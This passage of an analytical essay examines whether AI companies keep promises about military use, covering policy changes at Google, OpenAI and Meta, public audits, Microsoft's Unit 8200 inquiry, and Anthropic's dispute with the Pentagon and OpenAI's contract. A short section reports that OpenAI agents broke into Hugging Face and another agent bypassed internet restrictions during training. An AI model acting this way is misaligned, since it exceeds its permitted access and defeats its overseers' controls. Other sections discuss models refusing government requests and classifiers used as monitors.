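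Google's employees had forced the 2018 promise, but they had less influence by 2026. That spring, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal, a total that later reached about a thousand. Management went ahead anyway. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened staff, and that Google had shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the Maven protests. A current researcher said that many colleagues did not know about the contract. If these accounts are right, Google made its employees less likely to notice a broken promise and less able to punish one.

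### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, for example by developing or using weapons, but no longer mentioned the military or warfare. OpenAI did not announce the deletion, but The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported it two days later.

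A spokesperson first explained the deletion of OpenAI's ban on "military and warfare" uses by saying the company wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. He later added by email that it also wanted to pursue national security work that fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second reason explains the deletion much better, because "military and warfare" was already clear. However, the ban may have had little practical effect. In 2023 OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce it.

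In its public log of changes to the policy, OpenAI described that day's update only as making the text clearer and adding guidance on particular services, and did not mention that the ban had been removed.

OpenAI has since changed its wording again. Its *Usage policies* (2025) prohibited weapons development, procurement and use, and required OpenAI's approval for national security purposes. *Usage policies* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 21 October and put into effect on 20 November, keeps these rules and extends the approval requirement to law enforcement. It also allows OpenAI to grant chosen partners case-by-case exceptions to "certain restrictions". The policy doesn't specify which restrictions, so it's unclear whether they include the weapons ban.

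The 2026 policy requires all customers to preserve human judgment over high-stakes decisions, including the use of force. But OpenAI decides what counts as preserving it, much as the Pentagon decides what level of judgment is appropriate. OpenAI gave better notice this time, with a month's warning, and mentioned the national security rules in its log. It did not promise to publish the exceptions, which would show any military work allowed despite the general rules.

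### Meta

Meta opened its models to military use without removing its ban on it. The *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibited using the model for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI* (Clegg, 2024) announced that Meta was making its Llama models available to US defence agencies and their contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Anduril and Palantir. Scale AI, another contractor, was adapting Llama to help plan operations and identify adversaries' vulnerabilities.

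Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, did not mention the ban. NDTV described the decision as an exception to it and reported that similar agencies in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would also get access. Meta's 2025 licence for Llama 4 still contained the old wording, so someone who read only the licence would conclude that Meta forbade all military use, although it had publicly made exceptions for five countries.

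Clegg argued that American open models should become the world standard before Chinese ones did, and that their wide adoption would serve American security. He said that countries should use AI responsibly, and cited the principles they had committed to in the Political Declaration on military AI. The promise of responsible use therefore depends on a declaration that is also unverified.

Meta also has little ability to enforce its policy, because anyone can download Llama and run it on their own computers. According to heise online's *Metas Llama is used for military purposes*, Reuters found papers by Chinese researchers, reportedly with close ties to the People's Liberation Army, who had adapted Llama 2 into a chatbot for analysing military data. Outsiders learned of this use only because the researchers published it, which an army trying to hide its use would not have done.

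Companies can try to build their bans into their models. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that many developers say they train models to avoid producing material that violates their policies. Anyone can test this by asking a chatbot for help with a weapon and seeing whether it refuses. But a refusal by the public version is poor evidence of how a government customer's version behaves, and people who download a model can train the refusals away.

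### What audits of public documents measure

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, on matters such as testing, security and public reporting, and Apple joined them in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each company on every indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (about 76%) and settled the rest by discussion with colleagues.

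The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. The paper gives the average score for this as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but its scores for individual companies fit the 17% figure.

A zero in this audit can mean that a company did nothing or that it published nothing, and outsiders cannot tell which. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a full description of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them. The same trade-off between transparency and security that can block a treaty can therefore lower an honest company's score.

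Points could also be easy to earn. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, partly because companies that made no such models received the points automatically. The researchers also credited steps in the right direction even when a company's other conduct contradicted them. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

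The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, and the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices were already closer to the commitments. Downs and his colleagues raised the same concern about treaties.

None of the 30 indicators concerns military customers. The closest is whether a company reports which uses of its models are inappropriate, and every company except Apple earned that point. A company earns it by publishing a list of such uses, whatever the list contains, so OpenAI could have earned it whether or not its policy banned "military and warfare".

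Two broader scorecards have similar limits. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academic researchers compile from 100 indicators, reported in December 2025 that the average score had fallen from 58 the year before to about 40 out of 100. The fall may partly reflect harder questions, because the researchers had revised the indicators. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. In the same month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published an expert panel's grades for companies' safety practices, and none was higher than a C+.

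These scores help compare what companies disclose, but they can't show whether a company followed its policy when an army asked for something forbidden. The evidence for that would be in contracts, emails and usage logs. The GAO's auditors, by contrast, could question Pentagon officials.

### How Microsoft found out

Microsoft investigated a military customer twice in 2025 and reached different conclusions. In May, after staff complaints and press reports, Microsoft (2025) published the results of a review of the Israeli defence ministry's use of its Azure cloud and AI services. Its own team and an outside firm interviewed dozens of employees, read documents, and found no evidence that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms or used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft added that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry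 did on other companies' cloud services.

On 6 August The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had been storing and analysing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Azure. TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* summarises their findings. The system had operated since 2022 in a segregated part of Azure, and intelligence sources said the calls had helped guide air strikes. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its services for mass surveillance of civilians.

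Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to investigate, and on 25 September it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's account, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Smith, Microsoft's president, credited The Guardian, some of whose sources had information that Microsoft could not access because of its customer privacy commitments. The investigators never opened the ministry's files and worked from Microsoft's own accounts, emails and internal documents. Microsoft's promise to the public not to support mass surveillance therefore conflicted with its promise to customers not to look at their data in this kind of investigation.

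The first review may also have failed because some employees withheld information. According to a report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, senior Microsoft executives worried that some Israel-based employees had concealed what they knew about Unit 8200 when investigators questioned them. Interviews that find no wrongdoing are weak evidence if the people interviewed have a reason to protect the customer.

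The penalty was limited because Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel, and a customer that loses one cloud provider can usually find another. Microsoft closed the inquiry in June 2026, and according to The Decoder, nobody had examined the contents of the stored data. The company announced stricter reviews before deals with security agencies. These reviews may prevent some bad contracts, but they would be less useful against a customer that changes what it does after signing.

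Journalists took two days to report that OpenAI had deleted its ban on military use, about six months to expose Google's work on Project Maven, and roughly three years to expose the Unit 8200 surveillance system on Microsoft's cloud. Policy changes are easier to detect because they appear on a public page, while outsiders usually learn that a customer has broken a policy only when someone talks.

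### Who could confirm a pause

Until 2026, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February. Under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). A pause hurts a company most when a rival is close behind, so the new policy removes the promise in the cases where it would have been hardest to keep. Outsiders would also struggle to check the new condition, because they can't see how good the companies' unreleased models are.

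OpenAI paused some of its work after two incidents in 2026. In July its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company held back its largest planned run of this kind until 28 August. In September another agent got round internet restrictions during training. OpenAI then paused other training and testing of its most capable models, and other runs in which they used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

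These pauses were about controlling the models, and OpenAI did not present them as limits on military work. But they raise the same question about who could confirm that a company has stopped. OpenAI's many employees could confirm either pause, while the public could not. A company that runs data centres for OpenAI might notice a fall in power use, but it would have trouble telling which model had stopped training, and in August OpenAI paused only some of its training.

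There is still some reason to believe the announcements, because OpenAI disclosed embarrassing failures along with them, which a company would be unlikely to invent. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI would resume the work it paused in September once it was confident that it had additional safeguards. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had met that condition, since it judges its own confidence, and it would have had less reason to be candid about resuming too early.

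Holding back a product is easier to verify, because anyone can see whether it goes on public sale. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. A private version for a government customer would be much harder to spot.

On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators, who are independent testers working inside the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match this. Such evaluators could observe when a pause begins and ends. How far their reports could be trusted would depend on who appoints them, what they may see, and whether they may publish findings the company dislikes. OpenAI had already let METR, an organisation that tests AI models, investigate its agents' part in the Hugging Face attack, so outside access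 is possible at least after an incident.

On 29 September the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) describes it as voluntary and legally unenforceable. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force". An auditor could improve on the audits of public documents by reading internal records, but without a security clearance could not check how the military uses a model on a classified network.

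### What happened when chemical makers promised to behave

The chemical industry has a much longer record of voluntary promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. A few years later its main American trade association started Responsible Care, a programme that required members to follow codes on pollution and safety. In its early years the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that ignored the codes.

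In a 2000 paper, the management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, with other chemical companies. They used data on the toxic releases that American law requires plants to report, and adjusted for differences between plants. Companies with dirtier plants than their peers were more likely to join. Members then improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly.

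The early White House signers may have had little to change, but Responsible Care attracted companies that had more to fix. A company with a poor record gains more from looking responsible, and it can keep that benefit if nobody checks. Joining a programme like this is therefore at best weak evidence that a company will behave well.

The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger also found in 2013 that members' plants polluted more than comparable plants outside the programme, but in separate work they found that members had considerably fewer accidents. This may be because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. A 2003 comparison of four industry programmes by Lenox and Jennifer Nash suggests that the threat of expulsion helps keep out the worst companies. The chemical association later required members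 to have outside auditors certify their management systems.

If AI companies behave similarly, they will probably be better at keeping promises that protect them from their own disasters, such as guarding their models against theft, than promises that lose them customers. Limits on military use are mostly the second kind, because a company that enforces them loses a sale, while any harm from breaking them falls on people far away.

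King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required every large plant to report its emissions, whether or not it had joined the program. AI companies have no comparable duty to report what armies do with their models. Even a yearly count of the government customers exempted from a usage policy would give researchers something to compare with the companies' promises.

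## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, and the OpenAI contract

Outsiders seldom learn what a military asked of its AI supplier or what the supplier refused. In 2026, some of both became public because Anthropic sued the Pentagon and The Intercept sued for copies of AI companies' contracts.

### The two limits that Anthropic kept

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In March 2025 they began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work, which they accessed through other companies' platforms. That July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million.

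Military users of Claude worked under looser rules than the public. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that they could use it for foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon showed no sign then of seeing the two bans as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, while both bans were in force.

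In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause, which would let the Pentagon use Claude for anything the law permits. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the same two. For three months its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft wording by email with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Meanwhile, Hegseth's January instruction made "any lawful use" the rule for all the department's AI contracts.

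On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. According to an account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a finding that excludes a supplier from defence systems on security grounds. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats fit together badly, since they imply that Claude is both a security risk and essential to defence.

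Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and other agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day. Hegseth formalised the designation on 3 March, and on 4 March Michael emailed Amodei a new draft and wrote that the two sides were "very close here".

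### Who decides what is lawful enough

The Pentagon's main argument was that voters elect the president, Congress writes the law and officers answer to both, so a company that adds its own limits takes over part of their decision. Amodei accepted some of this, writing that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. Some critics of military AI share the worry. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, objected in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) to companies making wartime decisions that are ultimately a state's responsibility.

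Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a December meeting that it would have to call the company in real time for permission to cross a red line. If a ship's crew had two minutes to stop fifty incoming drones and wanted software to choose the order of fire, it couldn't wait for that permission. A ban on "lethal" autonomous warfare may not cover shooting down unmanned drones, but the crew would need to be sure of that beforehand. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, though an unclear limit can still make someone hesitate.

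A related worry was that the software might refuse requests. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its requests. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin found no sign that the agency was dissatisfied. But a similar refusal could do much more harm to a soldier than to a health official. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, stresses the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a mission-critical system reserves control over its lawful uses.

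The Pentagon also argued that buying elsewhere would not be enough to solve the problem, because its contractors build Claude into products they sell to it. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Michael repeated this on CNBC in November. He said Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management, and asked who was in the Pentagon's supply chain if not weapons developers. His description is fair to Anthropic's public usage policy, at least on weapons, but not to the contract Anthropic had offered the Pentagon, which had two limits.

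Anthropic's first argument was that Claude was not reliable enough. Language models can give answers that their developers did not intend, which is more dangerous when a model acts with little supervision. Amodei told Michael that the limits reflected what the company knew about its models' failures, and that it was not second-guessing military operations. The Pentagon could answer that it runs its own tests, and that its directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic ones. So the two sides disagreed partly about whose tests should count. A limit based on unreliability should also end once the model improves.

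The other argument was that "lawful" is a weak limit where the law is old. Suppose an agency buys a year of phone location records from a data broker, which it can often do without a warrant. A team of analysts might use the records to follow a few hundred people, while an AI model could sort millions by the churches, clinics and protests they visit. The purchase is equally legal in either case, and an "all lawful uses" clause would allow the AI analysis unless a court or Congress stepped in. Lethal weapons raise a similar problem, because Pentagon policy does not require a person to approve each attack.

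Gaps in the law are a reason for Congress to act. Whether a supplier may fill them in the meantime by refusing to sell is a harder question, but a refusal leaves the government free to buy elsewhere. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers, and nobody in the litigation denied that the Pentagon could do so.

### Two laws, two courts

Lawfare explains that Anthropic had to bring two cases because the Pentagon relied on two different laws. The laws define the danger differently, which partly explains why the company won one case and lost the other.

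| | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" who may sabotage a product or otherwise manipulate it |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit |
| Interim ruling | Blocked the designation on 26 March | Refused on 8 April to suspend it |
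| Ruling on the merits | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In her March order, Lin (2026) restored the status quo of 27 February and left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers. She wrote that if the government was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

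By August, Lin had the government's full record, which she called slim. The government's reasoning consisted of a four-page memo that Michael wrote after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour mid-operation. Anthropic's staff testified that they could do neither. The government offered no evidence to the contrary and stopped pressing the point. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon could not trust a company that had become "increasingly hostile" in the press.

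Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for speaking publicly, and the Fifth by denying it notice and a chance to respond. She also held that section 3252 targets covert sabotage, so it does not cover a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The law required Hegseth to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he had only asserted that there were none. The government conceded that no statute allowed his ban on contractors' commercial dealings with Anthropic.

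She put weight on the government's inconsistency, especially Michael's "very close" email, which he sent two days after describing the company as an unacceptable threat. Government lawyers told the court that they feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude regardless of what the contract allowed. That fear is hard to reconcile with the continued talks, because no contract could have removed it. Negotiating to the end would have made sense if the danger were the two limits themselves, since a contract without them would have removed it.

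The D.C. Circuit deferred much more to the government. In April it described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. It weighed this harm against the prospect of judges managing how the military obtains AI while the United States was at war with Iran.

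Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which concluded that Hegseth was responsible for balancing the risks of a new technology and had stayed within his powers (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority found it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send the Pentagon an altered version. The majority also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved them. It held that Hegseth did not need to find malice, and it rejected the free speech and due process claims that had succeeded in San Francisco.

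Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, apparently over the Act's definition of a supply chain risk. The case for a narrower definition is that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list of hostile acts such as sabotage, so it should mean something similarly hostile. On the broader reading, every company that trains a model can manipulate it. Anthropic said this reading gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The technology trade association CCIA also called the result troubling in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

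The majority reasonably argues that security officials can't wait for proof of sabotage and that judges are badly placed to second-guess them. But the government had conceded in San Francisco that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. OpenAI and Google also train their models and can send altered ones. The ability to tamper with a model therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon singled out Anthropic, which leaves the contract terms and the public quarrel as possible reasons.

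Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation it upheld still stands.

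### What OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its agreement on 28 February, the day after Hegseth's deadline, and revised it on 2 March after heavy criticism. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines and quotes parts of the contract. The quoted text begins by allowing the Pentagon to use the system for "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused to allow. The clauses that follow are narrower than the red lines they are meant to protect.

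| OpenAI's stated red line | What the quoted clauses forbid | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| No directing of autonomous weapons | Independently directing them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Cases where no rule requires it |
| No mass domestic surveillance | Intentional surveillance and deliberate tracking of Americans | Americans' data that the Pentagon picks up while watching someone else |
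| No high-stakes automated decisions | Decisions that the same rules say a person must approve | Decisions that no rule reserves for a person |

The weapons clause depends on the phrase "requires human control". Since the Pentagon's directive requires only appropriate human judgment, a lawyer could argue that the clause would let OpenAI's model direct a drone that chooses its own targets within an area set by a commander.

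OpenAI replied to critics that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so a later change would not loosen it. The quoted text supports this only in part. The sentence about testing cites the version of the directive dated 25 January 2023, but the sentence about human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. The White House ordered an update of the directive in June. If the new version were less strict, OpenAI and the Pentagon could each cite a different sentence of the contract to support their position.

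The surveillance clauses improved most in the revision. The original text barred only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information and otherwise relied on existing law. The new wording also covers personal data that the government buys, the gap shown in the data broker example. But it forbids deliberate and intentional surveillance, so someone would have to judge intent. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the service. Sam Altman said such use would need a further modification of the contract (SiliconANGLE, 2026). This limit is stronger because anyone with access to the account list can see which agency is logging in without having to judge its intent.

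OpenAI's best answer to its critics is that it limits how its models are deployed as well as relying on contract wording. It runs them only in the cloud, never on devices such as drones, and argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board. This rules out some weapons, notably a drone that must keep fighting after jamming cuts its link. It doesn't obviously rule out a cloud-based model that ranks targets and passes them to weapons over a network, where only the weak weapons clause and OpenAI's own safeguards would apply.

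Those safeguards include what OpenAI calls its safety stack, a set of protections such as classifiers, which are programs that flag or block particular kinds of request. OpenAI says that it runs the stack, has full discretion over it and can use it to verify independently that nobody crosses the red lines. If the stack works as described, it is a real improvement on what Anthropic had. But the published text does not settle what happens if a classifier blocks a request that the Pentagon considers lawful. OpenAI's discretion over its safeguards would then conflict with the Pentagon's right to use the models for all lawful purposes.

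OpenAI engineers with security clearances will work alongside the military, and cleared safety researchers will also be involved. They could notice things that a classifier would miss, such as an operator who approves everything a tool proposes within a second, but they could not tell the public because the work is classified. OpenAI's stated remedy for a breach is to end the contract. A supplier thinking of doing so would have to consider what happened to Anthropic when it offered to leave.

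The published clauses are excerpts. The Intercept (2026) objected that month that OpenAI had released only "snippets" and that Altman was in effect asking the public to trust him, Trump and Hegseth. *Is OpenAI's Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* (Glover, 2026) reports similar doubts about whether the limits hold under existing law and policy. Amodei was harsher, calling OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, but OpenAI was a competitor that had just taken the Pentagon's business from Anthropic.

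OpenAI said its contract had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's. That is partly right. OpenAI argued that other companies had relied mainly on usage policies, and Lin's findings confirm this about Anthropic. Anthropic's promises had few conditions attached, but it had no way to check whether they were kept. OpenAI says it can check, but its promises apply mostly where the law already does.

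### The records that The Intercept obtained

In September The Intercept published more than 400 pages of Pentagon contract papers, many of them heavily redacted. One was a version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, that would expand the July 2025 deal. It described "OpenAI Mission Models" as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government signed another document on 6 February, which indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded P00003.

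This is in tension with OpenAI's public position. Three weeks after that signature, the company wrote that it was not giving the Pentagon "guardrails off" models and remained unwilling to remove key technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work.

OpenAI denies ever agreeing to the phrase. Its spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the released document appeared to be an early draft from the Pentagon. He said OpenAI had rejected the wording and the Pentagon had removed it. The Pentagon said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI. But The Intercept had asked only for final, executed documents, and none of the pages it received is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but withdrew the confirmation within hours after The Intercept contacted OpenAI. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not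 the final version and that the correct one would follow.

OpenAI's account may well be true. A signature sheet can refer to a numbered amendment whose text changed before signing, and an official could have released the wrong file. Either OpenAI or the Pentagon could settle the matter by releasing the executed page, but neither had done so when The Intercept published its article. The contract update of 27 February has a section with the same heading, "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", but the Pentagon blacked out all its text.

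Even if the phrase had remained, it would not prove that OpenAI had broken its red lines. Khlaaf thinks it probably means little or no safeguards. A milder reading is that analysts need answers that a public chatbot refuses to give, for example about how a nerve agent spreads. The health agency's trouble with the commercial version of Claude shows why a government customer might ask for fewer refusals. Whether that is harmless depends on which requests the model stops refusing, and the released pages don't list them.

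### Google, xAI and Microsoft

Outsiders know much less about the other suppliers. Biddle (2026) found in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that all four companies agreed in their July 2025 contracts to build prototypes meant to "improve military advantage" and to exchange information with the Pentagon in both directions. The companies were also to forecast the risks their own future models might create. The Intercept had received only OpenAI's paperwork for classified networks and was still waiting for the other companies'.

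On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their technology on its classified systems. They were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA, Oracle and Reflection. In July the Democratic senator Warren complained in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) that the department had released virtually no details of the terms.

| Company | July 2025 contract | Terms for classified networks |
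|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Released, with redactions | Two limits that the Pentagon refused to accept |
| OpenAI | Released, with redactions | Partly public: excerpts from the company and redacted pages |
| Google | Released, with redactions | Reportedly "any lawful purpose"; text not released |
| xAI | Released, with redactions | Text not released |
| Microsoft | Not one of the four | Text not released |

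Hegseth's January instruction suggests that the unseen contracts contain an "all lawful uses" clause, and the reports about Google are consistent with that. The contracts may also contain limits that the companies negotiated, as OpenAI did. OpenAI says it asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every AI company, but it has not said which, if any, accepted. Until the texts are public, it is safest to assume that these companies have promised the public nothing specific about how the military uses their models on classified networks.

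### What a supplier can see on a classified network

The most useful evidence on this came from Anthropic's defence against the claim that it might sabotage Claude. Its staff testified that the company hands over a finished model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. After that, Anthropic can't change the model, shut it down or read the Pentagon's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. Lin's August ruling described the two bans as "a purely contractual limit".

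Anthropic could therefore have kept all its promises without knowing whether the Pentagon was keeping its own. In a June interview, Amodei said the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in connection with a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. Amnesty International has described the attack as an unlawful American strike that killed 156 people, 120 of them children. Amodei added that any such use of Claude would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines.

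Suppliers sometimes learn informally how the military uses their products. According to Michael, an Anthropic executive questioned a military use of Claude in conversation with a software vendor. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. Michael nevertheless cited the incident in his memo as a sign of hostility, so even asking a question counted against the company.

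OpenAI says it can see more because it runs its own safeguards in the cloud. If its classifier flagged a hundred requests to compile files on American protesters, a cleared engineer could tell a cleared manager, and OpenAI could threaten to end the contract, but the public would probably hear nothing. Microsoft needed journalists' sources to learn how Unit 8200 was using its cloud, and people who leak from a classified network risk prosecution.

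Enforcement also requires the kind of control that the Pentagon treated as dangerous in Anthropic's case. Michael warned in his memo of a supplier that could alter a model's behaviour or disable it. OpenAI's classifiers, which block requests and which the company can update, give it something close to this ability by design. The Pentagon has evidently accepted that from a supplier it trusts. But under the D.C. Circuit's reading, the Pentagon could cite a company's safeguards as evidence of a supply chain risk if their relations deteriorated. A cautious supplier might therefore prefer to make the promise without retaining the means to enforce it.

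### What the refusal cost, and what it prevented

Anthropic estimated that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers by 50 to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The Pentagon contract was worth at most $200 million over two years. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company, worried about being associated with it. The injunction limited the damage, and the surviving designation is narrower than Hegseth's original ban, so the real loss is probably smaller than the estimate. Anthropic went public on 19 November at almost $2 trillion.

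Anthropic knew the threat, had three days to think about it and refused, which is about as strong a signal of sincerity as an AI company has yet given on military use. A company that regarded its two limits as marketing would probably have signed. But the refusal also benefited Anthropic, since many consumers and employees approved, and it is evidence only about those two limits. Anthropic's older pledge to pause development ended on the day of the meeting with Hegseth.

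The refusal did much less to limit the Pentagon, which had a replacement within hours and eight suppliers by May. CNBC reported that the Pentagon kept using Claude to support operations against Iran after the talks collapsed. In September the Pentagon said it had stopped using Anthropic's products, including in Maven Smart System, its main targeting platform. In November Michael said the department was not using Claude for "war activities" or for the tasks Anthropic refuses. Anthropic's promise covers only its own model, which the Pentagon has replaced, so it would not stop the military from using another company's language model to help direct an autonomous weapon.

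The Pentagon had not fully broken with Anthropic either. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA, a Pentagon agency, had begun deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is especially good at finding software vulnerabilities. Michael, whose memo had called the company an unacceptable threat, told CNBC in May that Mythos was "a separate national security moment".

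## Surveys and experiments on the reputational cost of a broken promise

Anthropic lost government business for keeping a promise, but governments and companies can also lose by breaking one. How much they lose depends largely on how many people notice and care enough to act. Since 2007, political scientists have measured part of this loss for governments by describing an invented crisis to survey participants, giving them different versions of what the president did, and comparing their reactions. There is no similar body of experiments for companies, only a few episodes in which customers, staff or fellow researchers reacted in public.

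### Presidents who go back on their word

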